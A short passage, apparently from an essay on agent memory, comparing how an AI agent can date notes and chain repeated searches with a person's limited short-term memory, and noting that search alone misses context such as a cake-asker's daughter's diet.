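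The agent has some advantages over a person. It can date every note, so the model can see which of two plainly conflicting notes is newer. It can also search as often as it likes, using what it has just found as the next cue. Jones runs out of short-term memory when he has to get from *a* to *e* through a chain of equations, but an agent could fetch "*a* = *b*", search for *b*, and continue to the end of the chain. Repeated searching does much less for the woman who asked for a cake, because the agent has a recipe that answers her question and nothing it has fetched gives it a reason to look for her daughter's diet.
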